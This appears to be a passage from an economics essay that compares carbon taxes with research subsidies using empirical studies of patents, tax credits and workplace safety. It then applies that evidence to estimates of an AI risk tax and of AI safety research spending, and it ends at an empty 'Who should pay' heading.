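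Knowledge spillovers between competing clean-energy firms make a research subsidy more useful. But if those firms can borrow ideas from the rest of the economy, they catch up more easily, and a smaller tax is enough to attract scientists. The results also depend on how long patents last. In the 2012 model, patents last only five years, so scientists ignore any tax that comes later. Nowzohour cites work by Greaker and Heggedal in which patents last much longer and the research subsidy becomes less important.

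The models that favour subsidies are weaker evidence than those that favour taxes, because they leave out the rest of the economy, which is known to bias results towards subsidies. Research subsidies still perform much better in Wiskich's results than in Popp's. A government that expects to introduce a carbon tax within a few decades might lose little by starting with research subsidies, although under most of Wiskich's assumptions it would do better to start with the tax.

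### The cost per ton of American clean-energy subsidies

The United States has relied more on subsidies than on carbon taxes. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for building clean power plants, generating clean electricity and buying electric vehicles. In 2023, John Bistline, Neil Mehrotra and Catherine Wolfram compared the law with a carbon tax that would cut emissions by the same amount over the same period. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, they estimated that the subsidies cost $83 per ton of carbon emissions avoided, while the tax would cost $12 to $15.

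The gap exists partly because the subsidies make electricity cheaper, so people use more of it. The law also pays the same amount for a wind farm whether it replaces hydroelectric power or coal, and the same amount for an electric car whether it stays in the garage or replaces the family's only car. According to the blog, the true gap is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out the revenue from a carbon tax and the cost of rules requiring firms to buy American parts.

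These subsidies pay people to use clean technology. Fischer and Newell also found such a subsidy more expensive than a carbon price, though only by a factor of 2.47. The American estimate is a reason to doubt that a government can replace a tax with such payments, but it does not measure what the same money would have achieved if spent on research.

### Research for countries that will not tax carbon

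Fischer and Newell's model covers a single country, and the other three assume one policy for the whole world. A national government has a different choice, because its tax applies only to emissions at home but its research can make clean energy cheaper everywhere.

The crowdfunding site Let's Fund used this argument in an appeal for $2 million to support a think tank's work on clean-energy research policy. It expected emerging economies such as China and India to produce 75% of all emissions by 2040, and it ranked public research first among ten policies, ahead of carbon taxes. Its founder argued that Norway could in theory triple the $22 billion a year that governments worldwide were spending on clean-energy research, which would have a very large effect on global emissions, while a Norwegian carbon tax would have almost no effect. When a reader asked for an estimate of the emissions the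 appeal would prevent, the founder replied that the calculation involved many difficulties and gave no figure.

Fischer and Newell's results allow a rough estimate of whether a research subsidy could avoid more emissions worldwide than a carbon price. Their 50% research subsidy cuts American power-station emissions by 1.4%, compared with 4.8% for the $7 carbon price. If the new technology also cut emissions by 1.4% in other countries, the subsidy would avoid more emissions than the carbon price as long as those countries' power stations together emitted more than about 2.4 times as much as America's. If emerging economies do produce three quarters of the world's emissions, they will emit at least three times as much as the United States, so the subsidy would probably avoid more. This comparison overstates the subsidy's advantage, because the carbon price also increases renewable-energy research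 by 75%, which would benefit other countries too. The subsidy would also be less likely to outperform a higher carbon price.

The calculation depends on whether countries without a carbon tax would adopt the technology. They would buy solar panels that produce electricity more cheaply than coal does, but not equipment that only captures carbon dioxide. Likewise, AI developers in a country with no tax on AI harms might adopt only the safety methods their customers value.

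In Popp's model, which covers the whole world, research subsidies without a tax barely reduce emissions. But the model starts in 1995, and clean energy has improved much since then. Wiskich notes that wind and solar power supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2020, twice their share in 2015.

Another of Wiskich's essays suggests how far cheap renewable energy could spread without a tax. Using data from rich countries, he estimates that the elasticity of substitution between wind or solar power and dirty electricity is 3 or more, well above the 1.5 that Acemoglu and colleagues' model requires for a temporary research subsidy to succeed. But in his simple model of a power grid, the elasticity stays above 4 only until clean sources supply about half of the electricity, then falls to about 1. It falls because wind and solar output depends on the weather, so each addition is harder to match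 to demand than the last.

Research on cheaper solar panels and wind turbines might therefore take a country without a carbon tax about halfway to clean electricity. To go further, the country would need cheap ways to store power or to shift demand to windy and sunny hours. A government that funds research mainly for its effect abroad has good reason to spend part of the money on storage and demand shifting.

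## Observed effects of real taxes on harm and real research subsidies

The climate models assume that inventors respond to prices and that public money leads to more research. Economists have tested both assumptions on real policies. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what firms subject to a policy would have done without it, so the better studies compare them with firms that escaped it for a nearly accidental reason, such as owning a factory slightly too small for the rules to cover.

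### Low-carbon patents under the European carbon market

The European Union launched its carbon market in 2005, covering more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants in 24 countries. Governments issue a limited number of permits, which owners can trade, and every plant must hand in enough to cover its emissions. The system limits emissions instead of taxing them, but the permit price gives firms the same reason to cut emissions as a tax would, because a firm that emits another ton has to buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. In the first five years the price averaged about €10 a ton and was close to zero for much of that time.

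Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, tested whether even this weak price led to more inventions. They used the fact that the market covers only large plants. A glass factory, for example, needs permits only if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two firms can therefore have the same size and research record, but only one is in the market because it has a plant just over the limit. The study matched 3,428 regulated firms with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same country and industry, with similar turnover, age and past patents, and compared how each group's low-carbon patents changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

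The matched regulated firms filed 316 low-carbon patents in the second period. Without the carbon market, they would have filed an estimated 232, so the market led to 84 more, an increase of 36% (margin of error 20% to 69%). If the result also holds for the regulated firms that had no good match, the market led to 183 more patents among all 5,568 regulated firms in the data, an increase of only 9%. The percentage is lower because the study estimates a fixed number of extra patents per firm, and the unmatched firms already filed far more patents than the matched ones.

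Without matching, the estimate would have been more than three times as large. Low-carbon patents rose by 125% among all regulated firms and by 65% among all others, and attributing the whole gap to the carbon market gives 585 extra patents. But the regulated firms were unusually inventive before the market existed, so other events of those years may also have affected them differently.

Even 183 extra patents raised the total number of low-carbon patents at the European Patent Office by less than 1%. The market accounts for about 2% of the surge in such patents after 2005. The low permit price probably explains much of why the effect was so small. Using earlier research on energy prices, Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculated that a €10 carbon price would eventually raise the share of energy-saving patents by less than 2%, even if power companies passed the full price on to their customers.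 The small effect is therefore roughly what we should expect from a low price, and it is poor evidence of what a price covering the full damage would do.

This kind of comparison also misses any effect on unregulated firms. If the carbon market led an independent equipment maker to invent a better filter, the results would leave out the filter, and the equipment maker might even be in the comparison group. Calel and Dechezleprêtre looked separately at 12,000 likely suppliers and customers of regulated firms and found no convincing sign that these companies patented more or less, though they regard this test as only indicative. They also found that low-carbon research had not displaced other research, since the matched firms' other patents rose by about 2%.

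Some of the European emissions market's effect may have come from disclosure rather than the price, because the market also made firms measure and report their emissions. The American Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large emitters to disclose their emissions but doesn't put a price on them. *Grow in the Sun* (Chen, Hsieh and Hsu, 2025) found that after the government proposed the program, firms with higher estimated past emissions produced more low-carbon patents, and their emissions fell.

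### More inventions without cleaner production

Because a patent reduces harm only when somebody uses the invention, Calel (2020), in *Adopt or Innovate*, measured emissions as well as research. He matched 403 British firms in the European carbon market with 446 outside it, partly on the British climate rules that had applied to them earlier. The carbon market raised low-carbon patents and research spending by roughly 20–30%, or 100–150 extra patents and £350–450 million of extra research over 2005–2012.

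Calel calls these estimates more suggestive than definitive. So few firms do low-carbon research that a handful of them can change the result, and under some methods the effect shrinks towards zero. If the market had no effect on patents, a difference this large would still appear about 8% of the time.

Emissions per pound of revenue did not fall. The estimate is a 21% rise, but dropping five matched pairs cuts it by two thirds and leaves it indistinguishable from zero. Over the same period, the regulated firms reduced the number of employees per pound of revenue by 17% more than the unregulated firms did, so slowness to modernise alone does not explain the result. Studies of regulated firms in Sweden, Norway, Lithuania and Ireland had also found little evidence of cleaner production.

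Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite estimates that the carbon market cut emissions by 3–6% a year in its first phase, mostly because power companies ran their gas-fired stations before their coal-fired ones. Switching fuels required no invention, so a study that counted only patents would have missed most of the early benefit.

Older American trading schemes show this pattern even more clearly. When the United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide in 1995, power companies installed existing types of scrubber and bought coal with less sulphur. Patents on sulphur control fell. Similar schemes for nitrogen oxides and leaded petrol also spread existing equipment but produced little new technology. Calel suggests that the response to carbon pricing differed because governments had regulated sulphur for decades, so firms could buy mature equipment, whereas carbon dioxide was a newer concern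 and fewer good methods existed. If he is right, a charge on AI-related harm would mainly spread existing safeguards where those work well, and would encourage research where they do not.

Popp describes a study that measured technical progress by the energy use of home appliances on sale between 1958 and 1993, rather than by patents. Air conditioners became less efficient in the 1960s, when energy was getting cheaper, and more efficient after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Without the higher energy prices, air conditioners and gas water heaters would have been between a quarter and a half less efficient in 1993. This is good evidence that prices change the products people can buy. But efficient appliances save their buyers money, so the study shows how inventors respond to a cost their customers already bear.

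### Fuel prices and car engines

Drivers also pay for their own fuel, but taxes account for much of the difference in fuel prices between countries. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) used those differences to study what carmakers and other firms invent. It examined the car patents of 3,412 firms and individuals from 1986 to 2005, counting only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which excludes most trivial ones. It classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

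All carmakers face the same world oil price, so the study used differences in fuel prices between countries to calculate a separate fuel price for each firm. It weighted each country's price by how much the firm expected to sell there, inferred from where the firm had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985. A firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany would get a fuel price that was two thirds American and one third German, before an adjustment for the size of the two economies. A rise in German fuel tax would then affect this firm more than one that had never patented in Germany.

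Aghion and colleagues found that a firm facing a 10% higher fuel price filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones the following year. A 10% rise in the fuel tax alone had a smaller effect, about 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones, as expected, since the tax is only part of the price. The evidence that fuel taxes discourage research on dirty engines is firmer than the evidence that they encourage research on clean ones. The fall in dirty patents appeared under all three statistical methods the study used, while the rise in clean patents appeared under two methods for fuel prices and only one for fuel taxes.

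Higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, which makes sense if firms respond to running costs, since most clean cars run on electricity. This is evidence against another explanation for the fuel tax results, that countries worried about the climate both taxed fuel and wanted electric cars. If that were true, higher electricity prices should also have gone with more clean patents.

Public concern seems to have an effect of its own. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) studied 8,562 firms in the car industry that patented in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012. Firms were more likely to invent clean technology when more exposed to environmentally minded customers, especially where competition was strong. A realistic rise in both concern and competition had about the same effect as a large rise in fuel prices. But this pressure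 works only on harms that customers care about, as with the travel agencies in Tsoy's model.

The 2016 study also supports an important assumption of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, that researchers tend to work on whichever technology is already ahead. Firms filed 2.7% more clean patents when the stock of clean inventions by other firms around them was 10% larger, and firms with many dirty patents went on to file more dirty patents. In a simulation based on these estimates, the stock of clean inventions overtook the dirty stock by 2020 only if fuel prices rose by 40% and stayed there. If prices stayed at their 2005 level, the clean stock did not overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030.

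How strongly inventors respond varies widely between industries. Aghion and colleagues compare their result with those of two other studies. A 10% rise in energy prices increased clean inventions by only about 0.6% in the short run in a study of clean power generation, and by about 4% in a study of American car patents. Both studies counted more efficient petrol engines and similar improvements as clean. On that definition, the 2016 study's figure falls from 10% to between 4% and 6%. Estimates that vary this much within a single field can't be used to predict how AI developers would respond to a tax.

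### Insurance premiums and deaths at work

Workers' compensation in the United States allows a more direct test, because researchers can count worker deaths. Employers pay for insurance that compensates workers injured on the job and the families of those killed, regardless of fault. As Econlib's *Job Safety* explains, employers with high accident rates pay higher premiums, so premiums work somewhat like a tax on accidents.

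More generous workers' compensation raises premiums, which gives employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but it may also make workers less careful. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, compared the two effects using a 1982 survey of American households and new official figures on deaths at work. They found that the death rate fell as benefits rose, so the effect on employers was stronger. They estimated that the death rate would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

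Deaths are a good measure because a more generous scheme can encourage people to report more injuries, but hardly any more deaths. The comparison is weaker than the European one because it relies on differences in benefits at a single time rather than on a rule that separates otherwise similar employers. Places with generous benefits may also have had stricter laws or more careful employers, so the estimate could partly reflect those differences.

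The harm is also only partly an externality, because workers can ask for more pay to take a dangerous job. Econlib puts the extra wages that Americans receive for risky work at about $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars, more than 2% of national income. Employers can reduce that cost by making the job safer, so they had a reason to prevent accidents before any insurance law. A charge might change behaviour more where the victims are bystanders, because they have no wages to bargain over.

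Workers paid for part of the insurance through lower wages. Viscusi and Moore (1987) found in *Workers' compensation* that wages were lower where benefits were higher, and their 1989 results confirm this. The premiums therefore overstate what the system cost employers. Most of the saving on wages came from workers accepting lower pay because they could expect compensation. Viscusi and Moore estimated that only about a tenth came from jobs becoming less dangerous. Employers still had a reason to prevent accidents, since each one could raise their own premiums.

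Direct regulation of workplaces seems to have achieved less. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules and inspects workplaces. Kniesner and Leeth reviewed the evidence and found little sign that OSHA had reduced accidents and diseases, or that stricter enforcement would. They give more credit to insurance, lawsuits, research, and public education about hazards. Their list includes both remedies considered here, a price on harm and public money for research, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

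Premiums can follow risk in this case because accidents are common. An insurer that covers thousands of factories can see which kinds of employer have more accidents and charge them more. An AI developer could run a dangerous system for years without a catastrophe, and an insurer that looked only at past claims would charge it the same as a careful rival. The study is good evidence that employers respond to charges based on their accident records, but it cannot show that anyone would know what to charge for a disaster that has never happened.

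### A British tax credit and American research grants

Popp reports that research typically earns society a return of 30–50% on the last pound spent, while the firm that pays for it earns 7–15%. The gap suggests that much worthwhile research goes undone. The best evidence on whether subsidies get it done again comes from arbitrary cut-offs.

Britain gave small and medium-sized firms a more generous research tax credit than large ones until April 2024, when it merged the two schemes and kept extra support only for loss-making small firms that do a great deal of research. In 2008, the government had doubled the size limits, allowing firms with assets of up to €86 million to qualify. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared firms just below the new asset limit with firms just above it. It used each firm's assets from before the change,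 so that firms could not enter the favoured group by reporting lower assets. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works if firms on the two sides of the limit are otherwise alike.

In a 2016 version of the study, firms below the line roughly doubled their research spending and filed about 60% more patents. Each £1 of tax relief brought about £1.70 of research, compared with only about 45p for the 20% credit in the earlier example. In the 2023 version, the extra patents continued for up to seven years, and other firms working on similar technology also patented more, which is direct evidence of knowledge spillovers.

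These results apply to firms near the limit. The researchers think these firms responded strongly because smaller companies have trouble borrowing money for research. A large company with plenty of cash would probably already be doing the research it considers profitable, so the same credit might mostly pay it for research it would have done anyway. The leading AI developers are much more like this large company than like the smaller firms.

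Grants to small firms show the same pattern. The US Department of Energy ranks applicants for its small-business research grants and funds the highest-ranked. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared firms that just won a first-stage grant of about $150,000 with firms that just missed one. Winning increased a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and it also increased patents and the chance of earning revenue. The effects were largest for firms that had the most trouble raising money. The winners used the grants to build and test prototypes, which helped them show investors that the technology worked. Second-stage grants of about $1 million achieved much less.

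Howell's design, like that of the European patent study, understates a grant's benefit if the losing firms copy something from the winners, because copying narrows the gap between them. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured spillovers from the same department's grants. Some American states add money to a federal grant, so the study could compare similar projects that received different amounts because of where the firm was. For every patent that the recipients produced, other firms and inventors produced about three more.

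That estimate gives a rough idea of how large a subsidy should be. If all four patents were equally valuable and the recipient earned money from only one, it would keep about a quarter of the value. Appropriability would be 0.25, so under the subsidy rule the state should pay 75% of the cost. Patents vary enormously in value, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

For basic research, the path from grant to product is longer and harder to trace. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Committees of scientists score applications by field, such as cell biology, but separate institutes pay for them by disease, such as cancer or diabetes. An application's chance of funding therefore depends partly on which others happen to compete with it,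 so some combinations of disease and field receive extra money for reasons unrelated to how promising they are.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. More than half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. An official who judged a cancer programme only by new cancer drugs would miss most of what it produced. The result supports Nelson's view that nobody can predict which inventions basic research will make possible.

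All three policies therefore produced research that would not have happened otherwise. But the studies measured spending, patents and company finances, not whether health or air quality improved. A patented drug may never reach a patient. Patent counts could also miss the most useful results in AI safety, because a laboratory may publish a safety method for everyone to use instead of patenting it.

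### Reported research that was not research

Firms can report more research spending by relabelling other expenses as well as by doing more research. China taxes the profits of firms that it classes as high-technology at 15% instead of 25%. To qualify, a large firm must spend at least 3% of its sales on research and meet several other conditions. If a firm that met those other conditions had sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million yuan and research spending of 29 million yuan, reporting another 1 million yuan of research would save it about 10 million yuan in tax.

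Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that unusually many firms reported research spending just above the share required to qualify for a corporate income tax cut. Some had done more research. But Chinese accounts record research under administrative expenses, and the firms just above the threshold reported suspiciously low administrative expenses of every other kind. They had apparently relabeled ordinary office costs as research.

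The study estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research. The rest was real and had some value, since doubling a firm's actual research raised its productivity by about 9%. Trusting the firms' own figures would therefore have overstated the increase in research, but by less than dismissing it all as fraud would have understated it. The study's simulations also suggest that a threshold of this kind can work better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is common.

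More recent audits found a similar problem in Britain. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, checked a random sample of claims for research tax relief and estimated that error and fraud made up about 17% of the cost in 2020–21, and about a quarter in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms. The firms near the size limit had filed 60% more patents under that same scheme. The audit figure includes honest mistakes, and it comes from a later period, when more firms were claiming. Still, a subsidy can evidently produce a good deal of both real research and false reporting.

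The patent results are more convincing because a firm can call its office rent research but would have a harder time getting a valuable patent for it. Funders of AI safety have no equally good check, because much of the work doesn't lead to a patent.

### Subsidies that raise researchers' pay

Even honest spending can buy less research than it seems to. Most research money goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years. If a government suddenly doubles the budget for physics, laboratories will compete for existing physicists, and part of the money will go on paying the same people more for the same work.

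Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage surveys to show that scientists and engineers earned significantly more when federal research spending rose. The effect was strongest in occupations that depended on defence spending, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, a programme that seemed to add £10 million of research would have added between £6.7 million and £7.7 million.

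Higher pay also makes research more expensive for firms that receive no subsidy, so some of them do less of it. This widens the gap between subsidised and unsubsidised firms, so a comparison of the two groups makes the subsidy appear more effective than it is.

The effect on wages depends on the size of the programme and how long it lasts. The few medium-sized British firms that gained a better tax credit in 2008 were unlikely to change engineers' wages nationally. A national programme might, so ten times the money may not bring ten times the result. Over time, higher pay attracts more people into the field, and the extra money then buys more research. Where few people can do the work, as in parts of AI safety research, a grant programme that also pays for training would lose less of its money to higher salaries.

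### A price and a subsidy in the same industry

Nearly all of these studies examine either a price on harm or a subsidy, but in the 2016 car study, Aghion and colleagues also tested the effect of public spending on research into energy-efficient transport. To do so, they separated patents for making combustion engines more efficient from other engine patents.

| Change | Electric, hybrid and hydrogen patents | Patents on more efficient engines | Other engine patents |
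|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel prices 10% higher | 8% more | 3% more (may be zero) | 8% fewer |
| Public research spending 10% higher | 0.3% more (may be zero) | 0.8% more | 0.2% fewer (may be zero) |

Public research money had a detectable effect only on patents for more efficient engines, probably because governments spent most of it on energy efficiency and little on more radical technology. Higher fuel prices reduced research on ordinary engines and seem to have increased research on clean cars, though the second result is less certain because the patents are divided so finely. This fits the theory that a price affects every technology in the market, while a subsidy mainly affects what officials choose to fund.

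The table does not show which policy gives better value. A 10% rise in fuel prices takes far more money from drivers than a 10% rise in a research budget takes from taxpayers, although the part of the price rise that comes from tax goes to the treasury and is not lost. The study also did not estimate how much each kind of patent reduced emissions, and more efficient engines can lead people to drive more. It measured the effects of the two policies separately, so it did not test whether research money achieves more where fuel is expensive, as one would expect from the coal-town example for inventions that are costly to use.

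## Estimates of how large an AI risk tax or research budget should be

Carbon markets and research grants show that companies respond to taxes and subsidies, but they don't show how large either should be for a catastrophe that has never happened. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) started from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high, so Jones asked what people should be willing to give up to reduce it.

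### Consumption now against survival later

In Jones's model, society has an income *y*. It spends *x* on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ(x)*, which falls as spending rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*, which the model discounts by a factor *β* because it comes later. Society chooses *x* to maximise

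*u(c)* + (1 − *δ(x)*)*βV*

where *u(c)* is the benefit people get from consuming *c*. Spending one more dollar costs *u′(c)*, the benefit of the last dollar consumed, and gains −*δ′(x)βV*, the fall in the risk times the value of surviving. At the best level of spending the two are equal. Multiplying both by *x* and dividing by *c* × *u′(c)* gives

*x*/*c* = [−*δ′(x)x*/*δ(x)*] × *δ(x)* × [*βV*/(*c* × *u′(c)*)]

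Spending relative to consumption therefore equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when writing safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

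Jones cautiously assumed a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The formula then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. This result includes no value from future generations, since the model counts only people already alive.

### From 1.8% to 15.8%

To get more detailed results, Jones had to assume how much different amounts of spending would reduce the risk. In his baseline, the risk arrives after ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

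| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5 |

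Spending falls below the baseline if the money is less effective, because each dollar buys less safety. It also falls if the money is more effective, because society needs fewer dollars to remove most of the removable risk.

In the model, the right amount is zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

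### A problem with the yearly percentages

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Jones calculates that people would give up 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. This is half a percentage point of risk times the value of remaining life, which is about 120 years of consumption after allowing for people being older when the danger arrives. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, so society would pay about four times what the added safety was worth.

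The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Jones repeated the calculation in slides from August 2025. If the cost also covers all ten years, even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents in the baseline, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulation average would also be much lower.

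The 1.8% figure still holds, but as total spending over the whole period, measured as a share of one year's consumption. For the United States, that is about $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over a decade. Jones may still be right that society should spend a great deal, but only if spending is more effective than his baseline assumes.

### A tax from the same value of life

Jones's value of life implies a tax, though he did not calculate one. At $10 million each, the lives of the roughly 340 million people in the United States are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an activity that adds a one-in-a-million risk of killing them all does $3.4 billion of expected harm. A Pigouvian tax would charge that amount in advance, because nobody could collect it after the catastrophe.

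The tax is proportional to the estimated probability. If the developer puts the added risk at one in 100 million, it would calculate a tax of $34 million, while a critic who puts it at one in 10,000 would calculate $340 billion. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A year's work that added a risk of 12 in a million would incur a tax about equal to that annual spending, and at one in 10,000 the tax would probably work as a ban.

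A research budget depends on the probability too, but also on how much the money lowers it. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove a thousandth of the total risk. If the risk is 1%, the programme lowers it by ten in a million, which is worth $34 billion. If the risk is 0.1%, or if it is 1% but the research works a tenth as well, the programme is worth only $3.4 billion and the government should not fund it. With a 1% risk, the tax would be the same however well the research works, because it depends on the danger and not on whether anyone can reduce it.

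In his slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion. The spending is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 29 in a million, for instance from 1% to 0.997%. Under his baseline, $100 billion lowers it by only about 11 in a million, so research would have to be nearly three times as effective as he assumed.

### Where the probabilities and the effectiveness come from

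Jones's values for the effectiveness of spending are assumptions. He calls it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01%, and he cites no experiment or past programme for the claim that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. His simulations draw effectiveness from almost the whole possible range, which shows how much the estimates depend on it, but the averages are no more reliable than the ranges he chose.

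For the risk itself, Jones cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%, all well above Jones's 1%. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among people who know the technology, but much weaker evidence of the true probability, since nobody can check such forecasts against a record of past catastrophes. A tax based on the median would also be twice as large under one question as under the other.

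The survey is also hard to use for setting a tax because respondents estimated the danger from AI as a whole, while a tax has to equal the risk added by one more training run or release. A developer could accept the 5% estimate and still argue that its own model adds almost nothing because a competitor would build a similar one anyway. A research funder can use the total if it has some idea of what fraction of the risk the research would remove.

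### What funders and companies spend

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's results with an estimate that global spending was just over $100 million in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend at least 3,000 times that amount. The estimate was probably too low. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reports that it alone committed $168 million in 2024.

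The most recent figures measure different things:

| Who | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | The same |
| Thirteen philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving | About $1.9 billion | 2026, expected | Donations to AI safety, with some money counted twice |
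| Anthropic | About 6% of its computing for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety work, without salaries |
| British government | £415 million | Plan of 24 October 2026 | Four security programmes, including cyber defence |

The $1.9 billion is the sum of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The same list adds up to roughly $570 million for 2025. Many entries are best guesses, and some include money for other causes. The second-largest entry is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of the grants.

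Anthropic's 6% share comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If all of the company's computing went on research and the week measured was typical, 6% would be at most about $600 million a quarter. The true figure is lower, because much of the computing serves customers. But computing is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less of it than training a frontier model does, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

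The British figure, from EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), is too broad to add to the others. It includes £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which may protect the public from AI-assisted attacks without making any AI model safer.

Jones's $310 billion a year is about 165 times what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. The $34 billion a year from his simpler, more cautious formula is about 18 times what they expect to give. Counting company and government money would narrow both gaps by an unknown amount. If the cautious formula is roughly right, safety research therefore looks underfunded, but by far less than it did in the comparison with 2024.

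### How fast money can turn into safety

In Jones's model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, but how quickly the money is spent makes no difference. Spending $1 trillion in one year lowers the risk as much as spending $100 billion a year for ten years. The optimal yearly share in the model is therefore higher if the danger is only five years away, at 16.9% of GDP. In practice, extra money may achieve least when the deadline is short, because organisations need time to hire people and make plans.

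Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, already has this difficulty and writes that staff time is the main limit on doing more. A recruitment post for its AI teams, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Giving away $310 billion a year would take about 3,100 grantmakers at $100 million each. The funders on Manifund's list have about 140 full-time AI safety staff in total.

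One commenter on the post doubted that the shortage was so severe and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The post's author replied that such groups might spend the money usefully but still fall below the funder's standard, or might be awaiting assessment. They disagree over tens of millions of dollars, so neither gives much reason to think the field could soon absorb hundreds of billions. Rapid spending would also raise researchers' pay, as American defence spending raised physicists' pay.

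A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was applying the test governments use for their own citizens. The objection doesn't show that safety spending fails that test, only that spending which passes it may not be the best use of a donor's money.

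### Mitigation that is not research

Jones's model has a single category, "mitigation", for anything that costs money and lowers the risk. The COVID-19 comparison concerns lost economic activity, and research was only a small part of the pandemic response. In his slides, Jones suggests slowing down or concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine, as well as investing in safety research. A delay that cost the economy $100 billion would count towards his total even if no money went to research.

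AI companies already pay for some mitigation of this kind. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and that its new monitoring needed about 20% more computing (*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). The philanthropic totals leave out such costs, so comparing those totals with Jones's figures overstates the overall shortfall in mitigation.

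Customers may bear some of the burden of safety research by losing services. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a developer that divides its computing between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. A regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received while the technology advances to its final level. If the developer moves the computing behind those services into safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan describes these as scenarios built on judgments about the risk, so they are no better evidence of effectiveness than Jones's assumptions.

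### Who should pay

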